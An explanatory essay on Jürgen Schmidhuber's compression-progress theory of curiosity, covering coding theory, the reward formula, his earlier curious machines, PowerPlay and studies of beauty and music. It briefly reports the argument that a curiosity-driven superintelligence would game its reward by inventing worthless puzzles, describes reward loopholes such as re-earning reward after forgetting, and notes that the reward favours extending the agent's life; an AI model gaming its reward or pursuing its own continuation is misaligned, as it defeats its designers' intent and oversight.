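# The compression-progress theory of curiosity and what it implies for superintelligent agents

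## Prediction, compression and reward: the ideas needed first

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has been developing the compression-progress theory of curiosity since 1990. According to the theory, curiosity is a drive to find ever shorter descriptions of what one has observed, and science, art, music and jokes all please people because they let an observer describe something in fewer bits than before. Schmidhuber intends the theory both to explain people and to guide the design of machines. This raises the question of what a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would do if curiosity drove it, and what would happen to us.

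Schmidhuber gave one well-known answer in *Falling Walls* (2017), an essay for Scientific American. He predicted that most curious AIs will find space more interesting than life on Earth, which suggests that they would leave us alone. He added that some will stay fascinated with life for as long as they do not fully understand it, which suggests instead that a curious machine would keep us because we interest it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject both answers in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue in *Taking the AI's Perspective* that a machine with Schmidhuber's goal would do better by making worthless puzzles and solving them, and in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that a superintelligence would most likely have no such drive at all. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what counts as a shorter description and what the machine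 is rewarded for, so this section explains those first.

### Likely events get short codes

Suppose you have to store the results of 10,000 coin tosses, written as 1s and 0s. A literal record takes 10,000 bits. If the coin is fair, no method is likely to do much better, because there are far fewer short codes than possible sequences. Only two codes are one bit long, four are two bits long and eight are three bits long, while there are 2^10,000 sequences to tell apart. Grünwald (2004) shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any method chosen before the coin is tossed has less than a one in a million chance of shortening the sequence by more than 20 bits.

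Now bend the coin so that it lands 1 only a fifth of the time. Some sequences are now far likelier than others, and you can save the short codes for those. Any four tosses have a 41% chance of coming up 0000, for instance, so it makes sense to give that whole run a code of one or two bits. The general rule is that an event with probability *p* should get a code of −log₂ *p* bits: one bit if its probability is a half, two bits if it is a quarter, about ten if it is one in a thousand. On the bent coin a 0 costs 0.32 bits and a 1 costs 2.32. (Fractions of a bit make sense once you encode long runs together.)

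Someone with the wrong idea about the coin gives the short codes to the wrong sequences. Here is what three people would need to store the same 10,000 tosses, of which 2,000 came up 1:

| Belief about the coin | Bits for each 1 | Bits for each 0 | Bits for all the tosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 comes up half the time | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 comes up a fifth of the time (correct) | 2.32 | 0.32 | about 7,219 |
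| 1 comes up four-fifths of the time | 0.32 | 2.32 | about 19,219 |

Nobody in the table can tell what the next toss will be, but the person in the second row still saves more than a quarter of the space by having the odds right. The number of bits in effect measures how good the predictions are. You can also work out from any compression program which data it treats as likely.

Large language models are also trained to give high probability to the text that actually comes next. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that this is the same as training them to compress. They turned such a model into a working compressor using arithmetic coding, which starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each step, it divides the current interval among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to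 the symbol that actually came next. A likely symbol leaves a wide interval, which takes few bits to specify. With this method, Chinchilla, a language model that Google DeepMind trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

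### Counting the rules

Those figures leave out the size of the model, which is also needed to decompress the file, as Delétang and colleagues acknowledge. A version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size. At two bytes per parameter, the model itself takes up 14 gigabytes, which brings the total to about 1,409% of the original.

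A fair measure has to include the rules, so description length here means the number of bits it takes to store some data, counting the rules that shorten it. The simplest way to count them is the two-part code. You first write down a hypothesis H, which takes L(H) bits, and then whatever information about the data D is missing from H, which takes L(D|H) bits. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total. For the bent coin, the hypothesis is just the number of 1s in the sequence, which takes at most 14 bits to state. The remaining information takes 7,219 bits, so the description length is about 7,233 bits.

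Grünwald gives an example closer to science, in which you drop an object from many heights and record how long each fall takes. Newton's law gives the times as a simple function of the heights, so you can store a few coefficients, the heights, and the small errors between the law and your stopwatch. A very wiggly curve that passes exactly through every point would leave no errors to store, but its coefficients would take up the space you had saved. Counting both the coefficients and the errors stops a learner from getting credit for patterns that are only noise.

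It is less obvious how to count the rules for a neural network than for a coin. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a two-part code for a network requires someone to choose how precisely to write down each parameter, and that this choice shifts the trade-off between rules and leftovers. An alternative, which Delétang and colleagues also describe, is to have sender and receiver train the same network step by step as the data arrives. Then only the training script counts as rules, and the billions of parameters add nothing to the length. Large networks score much better by this method. Anyone who wants to reward a machine in saved bits must first choose a counting method, and two reasonable methods can give different answers about how much the machine has learned.

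### The shortest description, and why nobody can be sure of having it

The theoretical limit of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data. A sequence that repeats 0001 for 10,000 digits has very low Kolmogorov complexity because one line of code prints it. The first million digits of π also have very low complexity because a short program can compute them. A sequence of fair coin flips almost always has about the highest complexity possible for its length, and the shortest program for it just contains the sequence.

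No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to go through all possible strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This second program might be only a few million bits long, but it would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. Neither can a program that always finds the shortest description, because the length of that description would give the complexity. Trying all the short programs one by one doesn't get around this, since some of them run forever and no general method can tell those from the ones that are merely slow.

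A learner can find a shorter description than the one it has and check that it is shorter, but in general it can't check that no shorter one exists. Long before that matters, a real learner is limited by the time it takes to search. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore uses a time-bounded version of the measure, the length of the shortest program that produces the data within a given number of steps. Allowing more steps either leaves this length unchanged or reduces it, sometimes by a lot. The digits of π show how large the reduction can be. A learner that sees only that all ten digits appear about equally often needs 3.32 bits per digit, the same as for random digits, but one that finds the formula needs hardly more bits for a million digits than for a thousand.

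So any description a learner has is provisional, because a shorter one may exist. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the main statement of his theory, treats the history of physics this way. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that compresses a huge number of observations of falling apples and other objects. Einstein's general relativity compresses them further because it also accounts for deviations that Newton's law left unexplained. A superintelligence's descriptions are provisional too, since the proof doesn't depend on how clever the program is. A superintelligence might well find the shortest description of something and have nothing more to gain from compressing it, but it couldn't, in general, prove that the description was the shortest.

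Schmidhuber uses the term compressor for the part of a learner that predicts its observations and so stores them in fewer bits. Compression progress is the number of bits saved on the same stored observations when the compressor improves. Someone who first assumes the bent coin is fair and then notices the bias can store the same tosses in about 7,233 bits instead of 10,000, which is about 2,767 bits of progress. Many experiments on people and machines measure learning progress, a looser concept that can include any improvement over time in a learner's predictions or skill. Measures of learning progress usually ignore the size of the rules.

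### Reward

Compression alone doesn't make an agent act, so Schmidhuber relies on reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training an agent by trial and error. In the standard picture, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation from its surroundings, and a reward function assigns a number to how well things are going. The agent adjusts how it chooses actions to increase the expected sum of its future rewards, where "expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. It may therefore learn to accept a poor reward now for better ones later. Many systems also discount future rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Schmidhuber's formula has no discount and adds up reward until the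 end of the agent's life. He notes that it therefore takes into account the possibility of extending that life, which is relevant to very capable agents.

Reward in this sense is just a number, and the agent need not feel anything. The agent learns to do whatever raises the sum of its rewards, regardless of what its designer hoped for when choosing the reward function.

Schmidhuber divides the reward into two parts. External reward comes from outside the agent's "brain", such as a penalty for bumping into a wall, a bonus for reaching a goal that a teacher has set, or the warmth of a hot bath on a cold day. The agent generates curiosity reward for itself when it learns, which in this theory means when its compressor improves. A working robot would get both, perhaps added together. Schmidhuber's analysis concentrates on the case where external reward is zero, and the more striking forecasts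 about curious machines are easier to derive in that case than for a machine that also has a job to do.

### Wanting to know, and needing to know

The distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is easy to confuse with the last one. Instrumental goals serve some further end, while terminal goals are those an agent wants for themselves. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* gives the example of opening car doors, which people do because they want to go somewhere, and which hardly anyone enjoys for its own sake. Curiosity can be of either kind. A surgeon who orders a biopsy before deciding whether to operate has instrumental curiosity. The result is worth having because it may change the decision. This worth is called the value of information, and one can estimate it in advance. An agent with terminal curiosity wants to know the answer even if it will never be useful.

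People clearly value some information as an end in itself. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran a lottery in which each round paid either 20 cents or nothing, with equal chances. Before the result appeared, players could choose to watch five cards turn over that revealed the outcome, or five that were uninformative. Knowing early could not change the outcome, and the informative cards cost up to 5 cents out of any winnings. The 40 players in the first experiment still chose them in 44% of rounds and gave up almost 3% of the money available to them. Another 40 players did much the same. This is evidence that people will pay for information they can't use. It doesn't support compression progress in particular, because a fair lottery contains no pattern to discover, and the model that best fitted the choices assumed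 that players dislike staying uncertain.

Such a taste may have arisen because information is useful often enough for evolution or experience to have made it attractive in itself. *Metacognition of curiosity*, a psychology paper, cites Schmidhuber for a version of this idea. He argues similarly for building curiosity into machines. An ideal learner with unlimited computing time, he grants, would work out for itself when exploring pays off and would need no special reward for it. But real machines have limited time and external rewards are often rare, so he thinks it better to build the drive in from the start. The engineer adds curiosity only because it is useful, but the resulting machine is curious for its own sake and will keep collecting its curiosity reward even in situations where that is no longer useful.

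## How an agent is rewarded for compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber proposes a four-part design for building such a drive into a machine. The agent stores everything it observes, a compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to describe the stored data, the agent receives a reward for every bit the compressor saves, and a reinforcement learner chooses actions that increase that reward. Schmidhuber arrived at this design after nearly twenty years of revisions, and some of its features can look odd without knowing that they fix failures in his earlier machines.

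### From stored history to reward

The agent keeps all the raw data from its life, including its own actions and rewards. Schmidhuber calls this data "holy" because it is the only basis for anything the agent can know about the world. An observation that looks like noise at first may follow a rule that the compressor finds later, and the agent can only be rewarded for that discovery if it has kept the observation. Schmidhuber argues that even a human brain could plausibly store a lifetime of raw data. If a brain has 10^14 synapses and half of them can each hold 6 bits of raw data, it has room for about 100,000 bits per second over a life of 3 billion seconds, which is comparable to a film at reasonable resolution. This calculation only estimates capacity and isn't evidence that brains keep such a record.

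The compressor uses part of the agent's computing time to review this history. It might be a neural network that learns to predict some stored observations from others. The raw record stays in place, and the compressor works in a separate, typically smaller part of the storage.

The reinforcement learner, or controller, has to learn for itself which actions improve the compressor. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) gives the example of a world of red boxes, which each hold a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, which each hold a source of noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box, even though it has never seen that box's contents. Ideally the controller also has access to the compressor's current state, since a box is only worth opening if the compressor hasn't already learned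 its pattern.

### The formula

The reward at each step is

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

where

- t counts the steps of the agent's life, with one action and one observation at each step;
- h(≤t+1) is the history up to and including step t+1, meaning every observation, action and reward so far;
- p(t) is the compressor as it stood at step t, and p(t+1) is the compressor after it has had a chance to learn from the newest observation;
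- C(p, h) is the number of bits it takes to store the history h with the compressor p, counting p itself;
- r_int is the curiosity reward ("int" stands for intrinsic).

In the strictest version, p is a program that prints the entire history, and C is the length of p. An old program may not predict the latest observation, but C is still well defined for it, because you can always append the new observation in raw form.

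The formula works only because both terms use the same history, h(≤t+1). If a designer instead rewarded the agent whenever its observations took fewer bits this hour than last hour, the agent could spend an hour in front of a noisy screen and the next hour in the dark, and collect a large reward without learning anything. With the formula, moving from the screen into the dark adds the same observations to both terms, so only a change in the compressor can produce a reward. The reward is negative if the compressor gets worse.

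Take a sequence of 1,000 bits in which every second bit is a copy of the one before. Until the agent discovers this rule, the sequence looks random to it and takes 1,000 bits to store. Afterwards, it takes 520 bits, 20 to state the rule and 500 for the bits that aren't copies. The agent receives a reward of 480, the number of bits saved. If the sequence follows no other rule, the agent will never earn anything from it again. Another 1,000 bits of the same kind won't earn a reward either, because by then the old and the new compressor both contain the rule and both need 500 bits for the new material.

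| 1,000 bits of data | Cost with the old compressor | Cost with the new compressor | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied bits, when the compressor finds the rule | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |
| The same bits afterwards | 520 | 520 | 0 |
| A dark room, already familiar | about 10 | about 10 | 0 |
| A screen of noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The last two rows are Schmidhuber's own standard examples, though the numbers are only illustrative. In the dark, you only need to record how long the darkness lasted. On the noisy screen, nothing you learn will shorten the record. As Schmidhuber (2007) argues in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, paying an agent for compressible data would keep it in the dark room, and paying it for data that is rich in information would keep it at the screen. In standard information theory an event's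 surprise is the number of bits it costs, which makes noise about as surprising as anything can be. He rejects that notion of surprise and counts only data with regularities that the agent doesn't know yet but can learn. (An agent that had never been in the dark would earn something for finding out that nothing changes there, and would then get bored.)

The dark room is a bigger problem for some related theories. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have proposed that agents act to keep their prediction errors low. They acknowledge the obvious objection that such an agent should retire to a dark room and cover its ears. Schmidhuber points out that his agent has a reason to leave once the room becomes predictable, because it gets no more reward by staying.

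The subtraction has two other consequences. First, on a fixed history, the total reward is the same whether the compressor saves the 480 bits all at once or in many small steps. That total can never exceed the number of bits the history took to store at the start, so the agent eventually has to find new data to keep getting rewards. Second, a rule brings more reward if it covers more stored data. If the agent had collected 10,000 bits of this sequence before noticing the copies, the same 20-bit rule would have brought a reward of 4,980. That fits the idea that the law of gravity was a big discovery because it covered so many observations, but it also means that the agent gets more reward from a rule if it understands it late.

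### Counting running time

A program can be very short and still take far too long to run. Schmidhuber therefore offers a second measure of cost:

C_lτ(p, h) = l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h)

Here l(p) is the length of the compressor in bits and τ(p, h) is the number of steps it needs to reproduce the history. Because of the logarithm, making the program twice as fast lowers the total as much as making it one bit shorter. Suppose the 520-bit program from the example takes 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, which gives a total of 540. If the agent finds an equally long program that takes only 1,024 steps, the total falls to 530 and the agent earns a reward of 10. If it then finds a program that is 5 bits shorter but takes 1,048,576 steps again, the total rises to 535.

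Under this measure, an agent can get a small reward for doing the same thing more efficiently. Each doubling of speed adds one bit of reward, however long the history is, whereas a new rule that covers a lot of data can add millions of bits.

### Two loops instead of one

In the formula, the agent appears to act, learn, check its progress and collect its reward within a single step. *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) begins with this scheme, which works in a simulation that can be paused until the calculation is finished. Real environments keep changing during the calculation, and going through the whole history takes longer as the history grows. Schmidhuber therefore splits the agent into two loops that run at the same time.

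At each step of its fast loop, the controller chooses an action, observes the result, checks for a curiosity reward, which it counts as zero if none has arrived, and adjusts its behavior. The compressor runs in a slower loop, where it takes a snapshot of the history, measures how many bits the snapshot takes up when compressed, and tries to find a better compressor. It then measures the same snapshot again and gives the controller the difference as a reward. It repeats this with new snapshots until the agent dies. Some of this work could take place while the agent "sleeps".

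This arrangement can delay rewards. An agent might see something odd at noon and only make sense of it at midnight. The reward then arrives while the agent is doing something else, and the controller has to work out which of its thousands of actions led to it. Schmidhuber suggests signaling to the controller when each evaluation begins, which helps, but he acknowledges that the delays may put a heavy burden on the learner.

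### Why rewarding errors was not enough

In the first version, from 1990, one neural network learned to predict what the agent would sense next, another chose the actions, and the reward was proportional to the first network's errors. The reasoning was that a large error shows there is something to learn. As the predictor learns it, the error and the reward shrink, and the agent moves on.

This reasoning fails if the error never shrinks. Schmidhuber (1991) explains in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that the controller will then focus on the inherently unpredictable parts of its world, because it keeps collecting reward there although the predictor can't be expected to improve. This agent would get reward forever for watching the noisy screen, which yields none under the later formula. A process that follows exact rules but is too complicated for the predictor to learn has the same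 effect.

Schmidhuber instead rewarded the agent for improvement in its predictor, not for the predictor's errors. In one form of the 1991 machine, a separate module learns to estimate how reliable each prediction is, and the agent's reward is the change in that estimate. In another, a network learns to forecast how much learning will change the predictor's answers, and the forecast change is the reward. When the data is noise, learning raises the predictor's answers at one moment and lowers them the next, so the expected change and the reward are both close to zero. He tested the idea in a small artificial world with 100 states, some of which reacted according to fixed rules and some at random. The predictor's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

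Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a developmental roboticist, and his colleagues later objected to how the 1991 machine measured improvement. The machine compared its predictor just before and just after a single experience, which they thought could be sensitive to chance and would work only for a machine that learns slowly. Schmidhuber replies that chance changes cancel out over time, and that measuring on the whole history avoids the problem altogether. His second point seems right to me only for the later formula, since the 1991 paper specifies a small learning rate for the networks that judge progress.

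The 1991 machine also treated anything random as unlearnable. But an agent can learn a bent coin's bias without being able to predict each toss. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, therefore had the agent estimate probabilities and rewarded it for changes in its estimates. The agent counts how often each action in each state has led to each possible next state, and uses these counts to calculate the probabilities. If it has tossed the bent coin ten times and seen two 1s, it estimates the probability of a 1 at 20%. One more 1 raises that to about 27%, which earns a sizable reward. After 10,000 tosses with 2,000 1s, another 1 moves the estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the agent gets almost no reward once it knows the coin's bias.

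They defined three measures of how far the estimates had moved. The Kullback–Leibler distance is the most closely tied to compression. It is the average number of extra bits you use per observation when your code is built for the wrong odds. Someone who treats the bent coin as fair uses 0.278 extra bits per toss.

In their larger test, 99 of the 100 states behaved predictably and all the information was in the last one. Random exploration needed 1.6 billion actions to build a nearly complete model of this world, and the curious agent needed 26 million. In a smaller world, the curious agent did worse than random exploration for roughly the first 8,000 actions, because it first had to find out where it could learn something. These results show that the method can work, but a world with all its information in one state suits it unusually well. Random exploration is also a weak baseline, and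 Storck and colleagues wanted comparisons with better ones.

### Betting, whole histories and PowerPlay

An agent must be able to write programs to find the formula behind the digits of π, because counting how often things happen will never reveal it. Schmidhuber's overview describes a system he developed from 1997 to 2002 in which two modules, known as the left brain and the right brain, both write programs. One module proposes an experiment, which is itself a program, and bets some of its reward on the outcome. The other can decline the bet or accept it by predicting a different outcome. The system then runs the experiment and transfers reward from the loser to the winner.

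The modules can't win bets on what both have already learned, because they have no reason to predict different outcomes. Betting on a fair coin toss doesn't help either, since each side wins half the time. A module can win steadily only by betting on regularities that it has learned and its opponent hasn't. Measuring progress through bets also takes little computation, because the opponent's knowledge serves as the standard for what is new, so the modules don't have to re-examine the whole history. Since every experiment takes time that the modules could spend on other bets, they have an incentive to look for surprises they can find quickly.

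None of these machines checked its progress against everything it had seen, so a network could learn its way around one room, forget it while learning a second, and then go back and collect the reward for the first room again. If both compressors have to account for the whole history, forgetting counts as a loss. Schmidhuber made this the main change in his 2006 paper, where he noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet used such whole-history measures in experiments. That paper still dealt largely with prediction errors and listed program length as one of several possible measures. The following year he restated the theory in terms of compression, so that the length of the compressor counts too.

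The resulting theory is cleaner than the machines that preceded it and much harder to build. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, tries to recover something practical. PowerPlay is a method for training a general problem solver on tasks that it invents for itself. It searches for a pair consisting of a new task and a modified solver, and it accepts the first pair it finds that meets three conditions:

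1. The old solver can't do the new task.
2. The modified solver can.
3. The modified solver can still do every task already on the list.

Then the search starts again. Early on, a task as trivial as copying an input can qualify, but it stops qualifying once the solver has learned enough to do it without special training. Doing an old task faster or with less storage also counts as a new task, so the system can qualify by simplifying what it already knows, much as a compressor does. The third condition ensures that the solver never forgets a skill, which the betting system could not guarantee. Checking old skills may take much of the computing time, so PowerPlay favors changes that affect few of them.

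Schmidhuber acknowledges these drawbacks. PowerPlay takes whatever task is easiest to find and doesn't look ahead, so a long run of easy tasks can keep it from hard ones that would be more useful in the end. It may throw away much of the agent's history. Its basic form also replaces the number of saved bits with a yes or no. A later variant in the same paper softens this by adding up the size and running time of the solver across all tasks, and accepting any change that lowers the total by a set amount. That variant may forget a skill if the total still improves. Forecasts about a compression-progress maximizer, a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to maximize its lifetime sum of curiosity reward, don't apply directly to PowerPlay, because it never plans for a lifetime sum.

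### Earlier and parallel ideas

Much of the psychology predates Schmidhuber's theory. Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, said that children fit new experiences into schemas they already have (assimilation) and change the schemas when the experiences don't fit (accommodation). Schmidhuber reads assimilation as a kind of compression and accommodation as a kind of improvement in the compressor. In the 1950s Daniel Berlyne and other psychologists treated curiosity as a motive for exploring and stressed novelty. Schmidhuber complains that none of them gave enough detail for anyone to build a curious machine.

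Statisticians did give the detail for a narrower problem. The theory of optimal experiment design, which Valerii Fedorov laid out in a 1972 book, deals with how to choose the measurements that will teach you the most. Storck and colleagues present their method as an extension of this work. They add reinforcement learning, which matters because an agent often can't simply pick its next measurement. It may have to cross several rooms where it learns nothing to reach one where it learns a lot, and an agent that looks only one step ahead would never start the trip.

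Douglas Lenat's discovery program EURISKO used a fixed, hand-written measure of what was interesting, which suited the program less and less as it built new concepts out of old ones. In Schmidhuber's theory, what counts as interesting changes as the agent learns. In 2005, Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti proposed a measure called Bayesian surprise to explain where people look. They describe it as formally identical to the information-gain reward of 1995.

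### What the designer still has to decide

The formula specifies what the agent should want but little about how to build it. The choice of compressor alone can give two agents with the same formula and experiences quite different interests. Schmidhuber notes that if the compressor also has to predict the agent's own movements, the agent has a reason to invent new ones, such as dances, even if it cannot sense the result. If the compressor covers the agent's internal calculations as well, the agent can earn reward by discovering patterns in numbers without looking at the world. An agent with a weak compressor will find many things boring that it could explain with a stronger one.

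The theory also leaves open which learning algorithm the agent uses. Curiosity reward is hard for standard reinforcement learning to handle because it shrinks wherever the agent succeeds. A good learner has to anticipate this decline, and the usual methods aren't guaranteed to. Schmidhuber's ideal is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that makes the best possible use of its observations, but AIXI needs unlimited computing time. Schmidhuber's own Gödel machine, which rewrites its code once it has proved that the rewrite will bring more reward, is computable in principle but was still impractical when he wrote about PowerPlay. So an argument that starts from what the best possible curiosity-driven agent would do describes a limit that a real machine might fall well short of.

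Measuring progress also takes a lot of computation. An agent that takes in 100,000 bits per second will have stored about 3 trillion bits after a year, and the formula requires it to test two compressors on all of them every time it calculates a reward. Checking only recent data takes far less computation, but it reopens the loophole for forgetting. In 2009, Schmidhuber's list of open questions still included the conditions under which an agent could measure its progress both accurately and efficiently.

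Finally, the designer has to weigh curiosity against external reward. Storck and colleagues report that curiosity helped the agent collect external reward in one environment and slowed it down in another, and they leave open how to balance the two. In a simple world the balance eventually stops mattering, because the curiosity reward disappears once there is nothing left to learn. In a rich world that may take a very long time. Schmidhuber gives the example of adding the two rewards together, which makes one saved bit worth as much as one unit of external reward. If a robot's camera delivers 100,000 bits per second and its owner gives it a single point for finishing the housework, the robot could have very little reason to do the housework.

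## Beauty, music, art, science and jokes as compression progress

Schmidhuber argues that people behave much like the agent he designed, and that this explains a good deal of what they enjoy, including songs, proofs and jokes.

### Beauty and interestingness

The theory distinguishes beauty from interestingness. It holds that a thing is more beautiful to an observer the more briefly that observer can describe it at that moment. Someone who has seen thousands of faces can store a typical face once, as a prototype, and then record only how each new face differs from it. A face close to the prototype takes few extra bits, so this observer should find it beautiful. Symmetry also shortens the description, because most of one half of a symmetrical face can be predicted from the other. Schmidhuber uses the same idea to explain why many people prefer faces like their own. They see themselves in the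 mirror every day, which shifts their prototype toward their own face.

He applies the rule only to things the observer regards as comparable, such as two faces. Otherwise, a blank sheet of paper would count as more beautiful than any painting.

Interestingness is the rate at which beauty changes:

I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t))/∂t

Here D is the thing observed, O(t) is the observer at time t, B is beauty, I is interestingness, and ∼ means "is proportional to". B is easiest to read as the negative of the number of bits needed to encode D. The paper's wording makes beauty proportional to the number of bits itself, which would make noise the most beautiful thing, but the surrounding text shows that Schmidhuber means the opposite.

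Suppose you hear a new song several times and gradually learn how it goes. The numbers might look like this:

| Hearing | Bits needed to store the song | Bits saved since the previous hearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 5,000 | – |
| 2nd | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| 3rd | 2,900 | 600 |
| 4th | 2,700 | 200 |
| 10th | 2,650 | 0 |

By the tenth hearing, the song is as beautiful to you as it will ever be, but it no longer interests you. The curiosity reward follows the right-hand column, so it gives you no reason to play the song again. Schmidhuber thinks you should pick an unfamiliar song with patterns you can learn quickly, but not one whose rhythm and tonality are completely strange to you, because you would hear it as little more than noise.

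How much compression progress a song offers depends on what you already know. Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than many pop songs, and Schmidhuber suggests this is because most listeners have trouble finding its structure. For example, the frequencies of successive notes often don't form simple ratios. People who have studied the principles of twelve-tone music tend to like it more.

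Because of this dependence on the listener, he rejects the idea that beautiful things have an ideal ratio of order to surprise. The mathematician George Birkhoff proposed in the 1930s measuring beauty by dividing an object's order by its complexity, and the philosopher Max Bense later developed a version based on information theory. Such a ratio depends only on the object, so it doesn't change with the listener's expertise or with repeated hearings.

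### Drawings, discoveries and jokes

Schmidhuber has tried to make beautiful drawings with short descriptions. For a woman's face, he divided the sides of a square into 16 equal parts, joined some of the dividing points to form three overlapping grids, and used the grid lines to place the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth. He found this plan only after hundreds of failed attempts. Another drawing shows a butterfly and a vase with a flower, and each of its lines is an arc from a regular pattern of circles. The pattern has few large circles and many small ones, so picking out a large one takes fewer bits. He used mostly large circles to keep the drawing's description short.

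Some viewers call the face beautiful, and Schmidhuber reports that people who understand how the butterfly is constructed tend to like it more. This is weak evidence, since he doesn't give the number of viewers or any comparison drawings, but the drawings illustrate the idea well. Most people quickly notice that the curves fit together somehow, but few can say how. Schmidhuber attributes their pleasure to the process of finding out, conscious or not.

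Schmidhuber sees scientists as doing much the same thing as artists. Physicists run experiments to create data that follows laws they don't know yet, and an unusually large saving in bits, like the one from Newton's law of gravity, deserves to be called a discovery. Artists often combine familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts do separately, because the parts share something the viewer hadn't noticed. The main difference is that scientists state precisely what the new regularity is, while someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say which of their memories have become easier to store.

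Comedians also combine familiar ideas in this way. According to The New Atlantis (2009), Schmidhuber opened a talk on his theory with a joke about three condemned prisoners who each get a last wish. One, a German, wants to give a speech. The last, an Englishman, wants to be executed before the German. The Englishman's wish seems odd until you see that it is a response to the German's. Then one old stereotype accounts for both. The theory also explains why the joke is less funny the second time. It doesn't explain why you laugh at the joke but not when you discover that every second digit in a sequence is a copy of the one before, even though that discovery might save you more bits.

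Schmidhuber's last example comes from learning to juggle after age 25. At first he could keep three balls in the air for about a second, then two seconds, then four. He practiced in front of a mirror and noticed an "idiotic grin" on his face whenever he improved. His daughter later grinned the same way when she first managed to stand. He takes the grin as a sign of reward for a new and learnable stream of observations, which would explain why people stop grinning once they can juggle well.

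### What studies of taste have found

Schmidhuber acknowledged that this evidence was anecdotal. He proposed experiments to test whether pleasure is greatest while a person's predictions are improving fastest and vanishes once they stop improving. Most research on taste has not measured this directly, and two simpler theories can explain many of the same results. One is that people like whatever they can take in easily, which psychologists call processing fluency. This is close to Schmidhuber's notion of beauty but leaves out interestingness. The other, which Daniel Berlyne developed in the 1970s, is that people like moderate complexity, so a graph of liking against complexity looks like an upside-down U. Learning progress would often produce the same curve, because there is nothing left to learn from a very simple tune, and a very complicated one is too hard to learn. The curve alone therefore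 can't show that learning is what people enjoy.

Research on faces gives some support to processing fluency. López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, trained neural networks to compress photographs of faces without using attractiveness ratings. They then tested the networks on 597 new faces that people had already rated for attractiveness. For each face, they measured how accurately the network could rebuild it and how unusual a code the network needed, which together approximate a description length. Faces with shorter descriptions got higher ratings, and so did faces closer to the average for their sex and ethnic group, as Schmidhuber's prototype idea implies.

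Description length correlated only modestly with attractiveness (0.25 to 0.31 in magnitude), so it accounted for at most a tenth of the variation. People's judgments of the faces' social and emotional qualities predicted attractiveness much better, with a correlation of 0.70, although attractiveness may itself have influenced those judgments. The result supports part of Schmidhuber's account of beauty, but it isn't evidence about interestingness, because the networks had finished learning before they saw the test faces.

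In music, a note's surprise is usually measured as the number of bits needed to encode it, given the notes before it. Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, trained a statistical model on 903 folk songs and Bach chorale melodies and used it to calculate the average surprise of 55 real melodies. 43 people rated how much they liked each melody, leaving out any they recognized. Liking followed a shallow upside-down U, peaking at intermediate surprise. A straight line, with liking falling as surprise rose, explained 25.3% of the variation in ratings, and adding the curve raised that to 26.3%. Both models also allowed for differences between listeners. Gold and colleagues note that an earlier review had found the upside-down U in only 15 of 57 studies. *Body maps of the sensation of musical groove* (2025) reported a similar curve for pleasure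 in rhythms.

A second experiment by Gold and colleagues comes closer to testing learning. They played 12 of the melodies to 27 new listeners seven times over, without breaks. Liking fell with repetition, as expected if listeners had less and less to learn. But a learning account also suggests that the peak of the curve should move toward more complicated music, because listeners soon run out of things to learn in the simple melodies while the complicated ones become easier to follow. Gold and colleagues found no significant change in the curve. The sample was small, and hearing the same music seven times in a row may have annoyed people, but the result fits boredom at least as well as learning progress.

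Repetition can also increase liking. *Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* reports nine studies in which a total of 1,185 adults heard melodies in a scale that no established musical culture uses. They came to prefer the melodies they had heard more often. Matthew Sachs, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *What Comes Next?* that he suspects liking would fall again with too many repetitions. Processing fluency easily explains the rise in liking, because a melody gets easier to follow each time. Learning progress can explain it only if people go on liking a melody because they found it rewarding earlier, or if they were still learning a lot when the studies ended.

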